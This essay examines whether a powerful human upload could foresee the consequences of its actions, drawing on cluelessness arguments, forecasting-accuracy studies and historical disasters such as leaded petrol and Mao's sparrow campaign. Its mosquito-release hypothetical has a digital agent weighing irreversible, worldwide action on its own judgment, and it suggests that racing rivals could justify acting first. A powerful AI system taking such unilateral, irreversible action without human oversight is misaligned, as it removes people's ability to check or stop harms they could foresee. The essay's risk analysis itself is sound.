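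Lenman argued against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* lay out his argument. If nobody can know the overall consequences of an act, then consequentialism implies that nobody can know whether Hitler was wrong to begin the Holocaust. But everybody knows he was wrong, so consequentialism must be false. Whether Lenman was right about foresight matters more for the safety of uploads than whether he refuted a moral theory.

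Greaves shows that the unknown effects probably don't cancel out. Suppose each one is equally likely to make the world one unit better or one unit worse. The total of n effects then has an average size, ignoring its sign, of about 0.8 × √n units. That is about 80 units for 10,000 effects and 800 for a million. If the old lady's safe crossing is worth one unit, the unknown effects will almost certainly outweigh it.

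Yet Greaves thinks this simple form of cluelessness should not trouble decision-makers. Helping the old lady across the road might lead to a dictator in the 22nd century, but so might not helping her. We should give these two possibilities equal probability, so they cancel out, leaving only the benefit of getting her across the road.

This relies on a principle of indifference, under which people should give equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no more reason to believe one than another. Applied carelessly, the principle gives contradictory probabilities. For example, the chance that a stranger will take a red book from a shelf is one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but much lower if the options are all the colours. Greaves replies that this shows only that the principle needs limits, and that the old lady's case is clearly within them. Elinor Mason argues in *Consequentialism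 and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) that nobody can defend the principle independently, but that practical reasoning would collapse without it.

Shiller responds differently, arguing that the effects of everyday acts may fade if some events are genuinely random. Someone who puts the three of diamonds on top of a pack before a fair shuffle doesn't change the chance of drawing it afterwards. Similarly, sparing Angie may have made Hitler's birth possible without much changing the chance that somebody like him would come to power. The argument depends on unsettled physics, and Shiller applies it only to routine acts. An upload that caused human extinction could not count on later random events to erase the effect.

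Greaves is much more worried about what she calls complex cluelessness. It arises when there are real reasons to think one option's unforeseen effects would be better, real reasons to think they would be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Her example is a charity that hands out bed nets against malaria. Its evaluators count the children whose lives the nets save. But saving children also changes the size of the population, and outside funding may weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. Those indirect effects could be larger than the direct benefit, and there are serious arguments both that they are good and that they are bad. These arguments are of different kinds, so they can't be paired off like the stories about the old lady.

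An upload with great power would face complex cluelessness in nearly everything important it did. Ending ageing, for example, would prevent an enormous number of deaths but might keep tyrants in office for centuries. Thinking longer would help the upload find arguments on both sides, but it might still not know how to weigh them.

Greaves is unsure how serious a problem cluelessness is. Governments deciding whether to raise taxes and couples deciding whether to have children face choices with the same structure, and most people live with the uncertainty. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases and argues that cluelessness is worse than Greaves believes.

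The simple form gives no special reason to fear uploads, since it applies equally to everyone, even somebody crossing the road. Safety depends on whether an action systematically raises the chance of a catastrophe. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, shows why the chance matters with the example of a psychopath who considers wiring a doomsday device to a fair coin. Doing so would be monstrous, even though it isn't true that billions of people would die if he did it, because the coin might land the other way up.

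### Whether a kind person would hold back

A kind and intelligent upload could read all of this and conclude that it should be careful, just as drivers often slow down when they know they can't see far ahead. This is the best reply to the argument from limited foresight, because the upload would need only an accurate sense of its own ignorance, not superhuman foresight.

Caution works well when delay does little harm and the effects are reversible. Then the upload can try something on a small scale, watch what happens and stop if it goes wrong. Some delays would do very little harm, because at 1,000 times human speed the upload could think for a subjective year in less than nine hours. People also seem to like keeping their options open, even when it does them no good. In an experiment reported in *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002), photography students who could change their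 minds about which prints to keep liked their prints less than students who could not, yet most participants wanted the option.

Caution is much harder when doing nothing also has large effects. Suppose that an upload has designed a genetic change that would spread through wild mosquitoes and end malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year. The release would be irreversible. Nine hours of extra thought would cost about 600 lives, and a one-year field trial would cost 600,000. Suppose also that there is a chance, p, that the release would set off a disaster killing a billion people, and that the trial would certainly reveal it in time. Counting only lives, the trial is worth its cost if:

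p × 1,000,000,000 > 600,000

The trial is worth running only if p, the risk, is above 0.06 percent. A kind upload that estimated the risk at 0.01 percent would skip the trial. That would be the right choice if its estimate were correct, but the estimate would include only the dangers it had thought of.

If the upload had no idea what p was, that would not automatically favour waiting. Greaves suggests that someone in a state of complex cluelessness may hold a set of reasonable probability estimates, some of which favour acting and some of which favour waiting. A liberal rule permits any option unless an alternative is better on every estimate, so it permits both. A strict rule permits an option only if no alternative is better on any estimate, so it forbids both. Under the rule Greaves finds most promising, neither option is definitely permitted or definitely forbidden. None of these rules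 favours waiting as such. Someone could add a rule that does, perhaps because extinction is permanent and most other losses are not, but that would be a further value judgement, which the families of malaria patients might dispute.

Rivals also make holding back less useful. If a careless competitor will release a similar mosquito in six months, the upload can't keep the change out of the wild by waiting a year. It may sensibly decide to release its safer version first. Competitors who expect this have a reason to hurry too, and everyone may end up acting sooner than any of them thinks wise.

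The most serious weakness is that people are cautious only about dangers they suspect. The inventor of the fusion generator could have been very careful and still published the plans. Knowing that one overlooks things isn't enough to identify which of the day's thousand decisions involves an oversight.

An upload could avoid this problem by following a blanket rule against large, irreversible actions, even when it saw nothing wrong with them. Such a rule would give real protection, but the upload would still have to recognise which actions were large. Wentworth's objection that sharing information is also irreversible would apply too.

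## How accurately people have forecast the distant future

An upload would begin with about as much foresight as the person it came from, which depends on how far ahead the person has to look. Researchers have measured fairly well how accurately people forecast a few months to a few years ahead, but they have very little evidence about longer periods because few people wrote down clear forecasts decades ago.

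### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters usually give a probability, such as a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow. Nobody can mark one such forecast right or wrong, so researchers collect many. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time, and the same is true for every other probability they give.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. If it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. A good forecaster also gives higher probabilities on the days when it rains than on the days when it doesn't.

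The Brier score, which rewards both skills, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (f − x)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90 percent chance:

- If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
- If it doesn't happen, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. Exaggerating one's confidence makes the expected score worse. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70 percent and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the same forecaster says 100 percent, the expected score rises to 0.30.

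A forecasting score means little without something to compare it to. Anyone can get a nearly perfect score on whether France will leave the United Nations this year by predicting that it won't. Researchers therefore compare forecasters with crude rules that require no knowledge of the subject, such as "nothing will change" or "the trend will continue".

### Up to a year ahead

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested whether social scientists could beat such rules. The organisers gave them 39 months of data on twelve measures of American life, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. In the first round, 86 teams forecast some or all of the measures for each month from May 2020 to April 2021. Halfway through that year, 120 teams, some of them returning, used newer data to forecast the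 remaining six months. The organisers compared the teams' forecasts with the historical average, a straight trend line and a random walk, which starts from recent values and adds random steps. They also compared the first-round forecasts with those of 802 members of the public who had seen the same data.

The scientists clearly beat all three rules on only one of the twelve measures in the first round and on five in the second. They beat the public on four measures. Teams that used past data did better than teams that relied on theory or intuition alone, and simple models did better than complicated ones. The scientists' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

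The pandemic made this an unusually hard year to forecast. Many teams assumed that things would stay roughly as they were just before it, and their forecasts were worse for the first six months than for the last six, when some of the measures had started to return to normal. Social scientists might do better in a quiet year, but an upload with great power would cause upheavals of its own, so a turbulent year is probably the more relevant test.

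People have done better on some other questions. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts for AI in 2025 were about right on test scores, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care. Forecasters also vary greatly in skill. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study of "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. They could tell what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

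### One to five years ahead

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which made him wonder what the word "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He spent almost two decades collecting about 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most of the forecasts were for one to five years ahead. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

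The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, summarises the book as showing that pundits predict no better than a "dart-throwing chimp". Tetlock rejects this summary. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) gives a milder account. Experts struggled to forecast their own fields better than experts from other fields did. They also had trouble beating simple extrapolation on changes of leader, changes of policy and the economy. Their accuracy declined the further ahead they forecast, faster on some subjects than others.

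The book also found that experts who explained everything by one big idea forecast less accurately than those who drew on many. They did worst on longer-range questions in their own field. This suggests that an upload with a single grand plan for improving the world may be bad at predicting the plan's results.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose answers were known about three years later.

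Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent.

The forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the two groups had forecast 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes respectively. The experts expected more from both AI and climate technology than the superforecasters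 did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue, though they were far more accurate than those of a sample of educated members of the public. The participants' median forecast was considerably more accurate than their individual forecasts, but still no better than assuming the trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute partly blames the questions, many of which concerned rare events or slow changes, which simple rules predict well.

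The tournament's organisers also hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to believe. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 1 percent, and the median expert put it at about 6 percent. But the more accurate participants had much the same views of long-term risks as the less accurate ones. This is weak evidence that short-range accuracy and views of long-term risks are unconnected, because it rests on only 38 questions. More results are due in 2030.

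The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel that repeatedly makes forecasts about AI, so that researchers can see how people change their minds. In June 2026, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* described the first repeat of an earlier question, about AI's effect on society by 2040. The panel also forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive.

Nobody can score those forecasts yet, and early signs are mixed at best. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* suggests that the median panellist may again be expecting too little progress, though some expect much more. Surveys of AI researchers can't be scored yet either. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median date moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047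 in one from 2023. The researchers may have learned from the progress they saw, or followed an old habit of placing the event 15 to 25 years away.

### Twenty-five years ahead

Tetlock had also asked a few people to forecast much further ahead. In 1988, 13 people estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same, and also forecast which countries' borders would change or which would lose territory to secessionists. Tetlock chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance of being right. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

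The average Brier scores were:

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons:** specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| **Nuclear weapons:** other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| **Nuclear weapons:** "nothing will change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| **Borders:** specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| **Borders:** other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| **Borders:** "nothing will change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

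The nuclear specialists' 25-year forecasts gave an average chance of 72 percent to countries that did go nuclear and 9 percent to those that didn't, compared with 52 and 13 percent from the other forecasters. This is evidence that forecasting over 25 years can be possible. But specialists in borders predicted border changes no better than other forecasters did, and everyone's border forecasts got worse over time.

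All the successful nuclear forecasts were about three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, and India had already exploded a device in 1974. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small, that the forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and that the questions were favorable to the forecasters. The short time may have made the forecasters look less accurate than they were, while the favorable questions probably made them look more accurate.

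The forecasters could answer only in steps of 10 percent, and Tetlock told them to round anything below 5 percent down to 0. As a result, 65 percent of their answers were 0. The upload considering the mosquito release would have to distinguish a risk of 0.06 percent from one of 0.01 percent, both of which round to 0 on this scale.

The study also tested whether people understand how risks add up over time. If a country has a 10 percent chance of going nuclear in five years, and the risk stays constant, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. Most forecasters who started at 10 percent or higher raised their estimates too little for longer periods. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that people stick too closely to their first number, although the answers could also be reasonable if forecasters expected the risk to fall. An upload prone to this mistake would underestimate the total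 risk of making thousands of dangerous decisions, but it could use a calculator to correct its estimate.

In 1997 Tetlock also asked whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear specialists put the chance at 5 percent within ten years and the others at 13 percent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse than the others (0.85 against 0.73), even if their reasoning had been just as good.

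Tetlock and colleagues point out that history runs only once, so nobody can know whether the true risk of nuclear war in those years was 5 percent a year or a billion times smaller. At 5 percent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for 25 years is 0.95²⁵, or 28 percent.

For such questions they recommend a logarithmic score, which penalizes overconfidence about disasters more heavily than the Brier score does. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1 percent chance, another gives it a one in a million chance, and it happens. The Brier score is 0.98 for the first and almost exactly 1 for the second, so it hardly distinguishes them. The logarithmic score is −ln(f), where f is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and it is 4.6 for the first and 13.8 for the second.

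### The argument over futurists

Researchers studying older forecasts have to work with whatever people happened to write down. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, examined past forecasting exercises in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. According to *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, he mainly found that it is difficult to learn much of value from them. Most of the forecasts lacked probabilities, many were too vague to judge, and others concerned facts that nobody can now look up.

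One of his examples is a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. This was right if the forecaster meant new cars sold that year, which averaged about 28 in official tests, but too high if they meant all the cars on the road, which averaged about 22.

Another forecast, made in 1980, was that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. This was close to the true figure of about 6.1 billion. But assuming constant growth of 1.8 percent a year, roughly the rate at the time, would have given 6.4 billion. The forecaster may have understood population well or may just have extended the trend.

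Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was more encouraged by the record. For his 2022 essay *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he commissioned a team to score old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Heinlein did badly, but Karnofsky thought the other two had respectable records. Many of their predictions weren't obvious in advance, so being right about half the time was better than it sounds. He concluded that past failures don't justify ignoring forecasts about the next several decades.

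The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict the same year, in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. Most of the well-known futurists he reviewed had very poor records or made predictions too vague to score. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor famous for predicting rapid progress in computing, had claimed to be right 86 percent of the time, but Luu put the figure at 7 percent. The people who did well tended to know a subject in detail and to learn from their mistakes. Luu also thought the scores behind Karnofsky's essay were too generous.

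The gap between 86 and 7 percent depends on which predictions the scorer counts, how much credit a near miss earns, and whether "computers will commonly do this" counts as true when a few of them can. It is too large to come from small differences of judgement. Luu is right to be strict, because a vague prediction gives a decision-maker little to act on. But his strictness doesn't refute Karnofsky's modest claim that long-range forecasting isn't hopeless.

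Being "not hopeless" at forecasting is a low standard for an upload with great power. Even Asimov's record would be alarming in someone who acted irreversibly on every prediction. Hit rates also leave out whatever the futurists failed to mention. Someone in 1930 who predicted a refrigerator in every home would have scored a hit, with no penalty for failing to foresee that the gases inside would damage the ozone layer.

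### Forecasting the effects of your own actions

Almost all these forecasters were predicting events they could not influence. Somebody deciding whether to act needs to predict how acting would change the future, and a person who is good at forecasting events can still be bad at predicting the effects of their own actions.

Suppose mayors impose curfews whenever their cities are tense. A tense city has an 80 percent chance of a riot without a curfew and a 60 percent chance with one, and a calm city has a 2 percent chance. A journalist who knows only whether a city has a curfew should put the chance of a riot at 60 percent if it does and 2 percent if it doesn't. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but a mayor who relied on them would think curfews cause riots, when they prevent some.

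Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* divides such questions into three kinds. An ordinary question might be who will win an election. A conditional question might be how likely a stock market crash is if a particular party wins, and a causal question might be whether that party's victory would make a crash more likely. The journalist's forecasts about riots were conditional, but the mayor needed a causal one. AI forecasters tested by the Forecasting Research Institute in about 2025 did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, so skill at one kind doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

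None of the large studies directly tests causal forecasting. The social scientists didn't predict what a policy would do to life satisfaction, and Tetlock's specialists didn't predict what sanctions would do to North Korea. The home buyers in Odermatt and Stutzer's survey came closer, since they forecast how satisfied they would be after a move they had chosen, but they didn't forecast how satisfied they would have been if they had stayed put.

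Some smaller experiments have tested how well people predict the effects of an intervention. In 2018 the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope published forecasts by 208 academics of how well 15 different incentives would motivate people to do a dull task on a computer. The average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than almost all the individual forecasts. In 2021 Katherine Milkman and colleagues reported on 54 programmes to get gym members to exercise more, which they had tested on about 61,000 people. Independent judges failed to predict which programmes would work best. These experiments lasted from minutes to weeks and changed one familiar behaviour, whereas ending ageing or redesigning an economy would change far more over a much longer time.

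*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) observes that everyone who makes a decision is implicitly forecasting what will happen. So people practise forecasting all the time, but they rarely write down their predictions and almost never see what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

Great power would make some forecasts easier. A homeowner with a thermostat can predict tomorrow's indoor temperature better than a meteorologist can, and an upload that controlled a country's budget could predict next year's spending. But controlling the intended result doesn't help predict side effects. Great power would also make crude rules like "nothing will change" less reliable. That rule is hard to beat because the world usually changes slowly, but a powerful upload could make it change quickly.

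### Questions nobody has tested

No study has scored probability forecasts more than 25 years old. Tetlock's 50-year and 100-year forecasts of nuclear war run to 2047 and 2097. The specialists and the other forecasters gave almost the same answers, about 30 percent for 2047 and 40 percent for 2097, so the specialists' better record on earlier questions doesn't help anyone choose between the two groups' forecasts.

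Nobody has tested forecasts of very unlikely disasters well either. Checking a forecast of "one in a million" would require the outcomes of millions of comparable forecasts, and no such record exists for the disasters an upload might cause. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) say in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to threats to human survival, because the answers arrive slowly and there are few good substitutes to score in the meantime. Better forecasters don't remove this problem. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that AI programs almost matched professionals in one contest, with the humans ahead by a statistically insignificant margin, but that contest tested forecasts over months.

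An even larger gap is that the organisers of these tournaments wrote the questions. A forecaster who had never thought about nuclear weapons in Pakistan still had to give a probability when asked about them. Wentworth's inventor could probably have given a sensible answer if somebody had asked whether the generator could become a bomb. The studies measure how well people answer questions they are given, but an upload acting alone would first have to think of the questions.

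## What well-meant action on a large scale has caused

People who set out to change the world have to think of the right questions themselves. In a few well-documented cases, some of these people did enormous harm and others succeeded completely. The difference depended partly on their intentions and partly on whether someone else could see the harm and make them stop.

### Thomas Midgley's two inventions

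In the early 1920s, petrol tended to explode too early in powerful car engines, a fault called knocking. In 1922 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to the fuel cured it. General Motors wanted faster cars to compete with Ford's. Many people also feared that oil would run short, so an additive that got more out of each gallon seemed good for the public as well as for profits.

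Doctors already knew that lead was a poison. Rosner and Markowitz describe in *A 'Gift of God'?* how a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in October 1922 that lead dust would hang over busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked about this, Midgley replied that the question had received very serious consideration. He said there were no experimental data, but he was confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect. Leaded petrol went on sale about a month later.

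In October 1924, five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant that processed the lead additive for petrol died, and 35 others had tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. New York and several other places banned leaded petrol. At a government conference in May 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would build up so slowly that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the government noticed. The makers suspended sales. A committee of eminent scientists then studied 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and within seven months found no good grounds for a ban. The committee warned that longer use might still cause chronic disease, and urged the government to keep investigating. The government didn't, and the company that sold the additive paid for the later research.

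Henderson was right. By the early 1970s American cars were emitting 200,000 tons of lead a year, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. Clair Patterson, a geochemist who kept finding lead contamination in his samples while trying to measure the age of the Earth, was one of the first outsiders to raise the alarm. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that independent scientists eventually showed that people carried hundreds of times as much lead as before the industrial revolution. The United States began removing lead from petrol in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters in new cars. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

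A 2022 review, *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, attributes lower intelligence in millions of children and early deaths among millions of adults to leaded gasoline. That year, Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that childhood exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of about 2.6 points.

Leaded petrol is fairly weak evidence about kind people, though. Needleman and Gee write that alcohol would have worked equally well and that experts thought it cleaner, but it promised much less profit. Executives also falsely claimed that there was no alternative, according to Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history*. A kinder inventor might have chosen alcohol. The committee is more relevant to uploads, because its members had nothing to sell. They suspected that the harm might take years to appear, but they ran a study too short to detect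 it and let sales resume.

Midgley's other invention is a better test of good intentions. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 Midgley's team found a replacement among the chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which are neither flammable nor poisonous. He demonstrated this in 1930 by inhaling a lungful and blowing out a candle with it.

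CFCs hardly react with anything, which makes them safe in a kitchen but also lets them last long enough to drift into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them up there and releases chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields life from that light. Nobody warned of this for more than 40 years. In 1973 James Lovelock, who had been the first to measure CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard.

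Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the chemistry a year later. They worked it out in only months, so much of the difficulty was in thinking to ask where the gas ended up. But some of the measurements they needed didn't exist in 1930. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above one of its stations had fallen by about a third.

The world was also lucky. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that industry might have developed similar compounds with bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. An ozone hole might then have appeared everywhere, in every season, by the 1970s, before anybody knew enough to explain it.

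### China's campaign against sparrows

In 1955 farmers complained to Mao Zedong that sparrows ate their grain. Mao put sparrows, along with flies, mosquitoes and rats, on a list of pests that China was to eliminate within seven years. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the campaign and estimate the damage in *Campaigning for Extinction*.

Chinese biologists objected. Adult sparrows do eat grain, but they feed their chicks mostly on insects, including some that destroy crops. The biologist Zhu Xi cited Frederick the Great of Prussia, who had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests and ended up importing new sparrows. Zhu asked for more research before anyone decided, but Mao went ahead.

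From 1958, millions of people in China smashed sparrows' nests and banged pots to keep the birds from landing until they dropped from exhaustion. When the Polish embassy in Beijing refused to let the crowds in, they surrounded it and drummed for two days, and the staff had to clear away dead sparrows with shovels. The campaign killed about two billion birds in two years. By the end of 1959, insects were stripping the trees in major cities, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences sent Mao a report on what sparrows eat. In March 1960 he replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests to be killed. China reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, though this is hard to confirm.

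Nobody had counted China's sparrows before the campaign, so Frank and colleagues used climate, soil and elevation to estimate how suitable each county was for them. They then compared harvests in more and less suitable counties before and after 1958. Harvests in the more suitable counties had not been falling behind before the campaign. After it began, a county one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows lost an extra 5.3 percent of its rice and 8.7 percent of its wheat. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, did better in the more suitable counties. This supports the idea that insects did the damage.

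By one calculation, killing sparrows caused about a fifth of the crop losses in China's Great Famine of 1959–61 and 1.95 million of its deaths. Estimates of the famine's total deaths range from 16.5 to 45 million.

The loss of the sparrows alone would probably not have killed so many people. The state took a quota of grain from each county, and it raised the quota in the places that had lost the most sparrows as their harvests shrank. Local officials had also been exaggerating harvests to meet their targets, so the government had poor information about the food supply. It did not correct the quotas until 1961, after the worst year of deaths.

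The harvest estimates are firmer than the death toll. Frank and colleagues measured suitability in two ways, and only one shows a statistically clear rise in deaths for 1958–61 as a whole. They also had no systematic records of where the insect outbreaks occurred.

Historians disagree about motives. Frank and colleagues think that the government sincerely expected more grain, which would explain the higher quotas. As late as 1960 a vice-premier credited the campaign with steadily growing yields. The historian Frank Dikötter's much harsher account, *Mao's Great Famine* (2010), describes leaders who kept taking grain when they knew that people were starving. It quotes Mao as saying in 1959 that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Other historians reply that Mao was speaking figuratively about cutting the number of industrial projects.

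This dispute matters more for the grain quotas than for the killing of sparrows. Nobody suggests that Mao meant to cause a plague of locusts, and a kinder ruler who listened to the same farmers could have made the same mistake. But a kinder ruler would probably have stopped taking grain from hungry counties sooner.

VoxDev, a website about development economics, attributes the catastrophe to a failure to anticipate second-order effects. Zhu Xi did anticipate them, but Mao did not, and he had enough power to overrule Zhu.

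### Two calculations about bombs

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the worry that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon concluded that it almost certainly wouldn't, and the first test went ahead in July 1945. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the fuller calculation in 1946.

Two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they collide hard enough to fuse. The reaction would spread through the atmosphere only if it heated the air faster than the air lost energy as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses at the temperatures involved, so the physicists assumed a rate near the highest they thought possible. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered, by a factor of about 1.6 in the worst case. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

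The designers of Castle Bravo were less careful about what they didn't know, and the bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected force. Their fuel was 40 percent lithium-6, which turns into tritium when it absorbs a neutron. The tritium then fuses and releases energy. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which they had expected to be inert. But a fast enough neutron also splits lithium-7, which produces tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause more reactions.

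Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013) calls it the greatest radiological disaster in American history. Public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

Los Alamos scientists did both calculations, so a difference in ability probably doesn't explain why only one was right. The first group assumed the worst where they lacked data, while the second assumed that an ingredient they didn't fully understand would do nothing.

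Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg drew a general lesson about such calculations in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When an argument gives a very small risk, most of the real risk may come from the chance that the argument is wrong:

total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

The upload that was considering the mosquito release put the risk of disaster at 0.01 percent, and a field trial was worthwhile only if the risk was above 0.06 percent. Suppose it also allowed for a 1 percent chance that its reasoning was flawed, and a 10 percent risk of disaster in that case. The total risk would be 0.99 × 0.01 percent + 0.01 × 10 percent, or about 0.11 percent, so it should run the trial. The 1 percent and the 10 percent are hard to choose, because the upload could fix any flaw that it could describe.

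### What planned failures have in common

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott looked for a pattern in well-meant schemes that had failed, including one in German forestry. From the late 18th century, foresters cleared mixed woodland and planted spruce in straight rows, which made the timber easy to count and cut. The first crop grew very well, partly because the old forest had enriched the soil. Later crops yielded 20 to 30 percent less. The foresters had removed the undergrowth, dead wood and animals because none of these appeared in their timber accounts.

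Scott argues that nobody can manage something large from a distance without simplifying it, and that planners then remake the real thing to match the simplified version. In his account, the worst disasters also required planners with too much faith in their own science, a state with the power to impose the plan, and a population too weak to resist. He thought such planners tended to ignore the practical knowledge of local people.

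China in 1958 had all of these conditions. Officials could count the grain a sparrow ate, but nobody counted the insects it would have eaten. The case doesn't fit Scott's view of local knowledge, though, because farmers complained about the sparrows and scientists in Beijing defended the birds. Leaded petrol doesn't fit Scott's account very well either, since it spread in a democracy with a free press, after several governments had banned it.

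An upload with great power would meet Scott's condition about power by definition. It might have less need to simplify than any ministry, because a thousand fast copies could study every village separately. But this would help only with details that the copies thought worth studying. The German foresters walked through their woods every day and still overlooked details that mattered.

### Large actions that worked

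When the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox in 1967, the disease was killing about two million people a year. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. The whole effort cost around $300 million.

The campaign was large and its result was meant to be permanent, but it was much less risky than the one against sparrows. Doctors had been using smallpox vaccine for 170 years, and many countries had already eliminated the disease. The virus lived only in people, so animals couldn't reintroduce it. The campaign's methods also changed. The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the population. In eastern Nigeria in late 1966, William Foege's team didn't have enough vaccine for that, so they vaccinated only the people around each outbreak. This worked so well that other countries adopted it.

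Eradicating smallpox also caused harm, though very little compared with the two million deaths a year from the disease. The vaccine killed about one in a million first-time recipients, and some teams in South Asia vaccinated people by force. Once routine vaccination ended, fewer people had immunity to mpox, a related disease that has since become more common. In 1978, a photographer who worked above a laboratory in Birmingham caught smallpox and died.

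Good motives and expert staff do not by themselves explain the result. The same organisation started a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955 and abandoned that goal in 1969, partly because mosquitoes had become resistant to DDT, the main insecticide.

Governments also acted to reverse the damage from CFCs. In 1987 two dozen of them signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The treaty provided for regular scientific reviews, and in 1990 its members agreed to phase out these CFCs completely. Every country eventually joined. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

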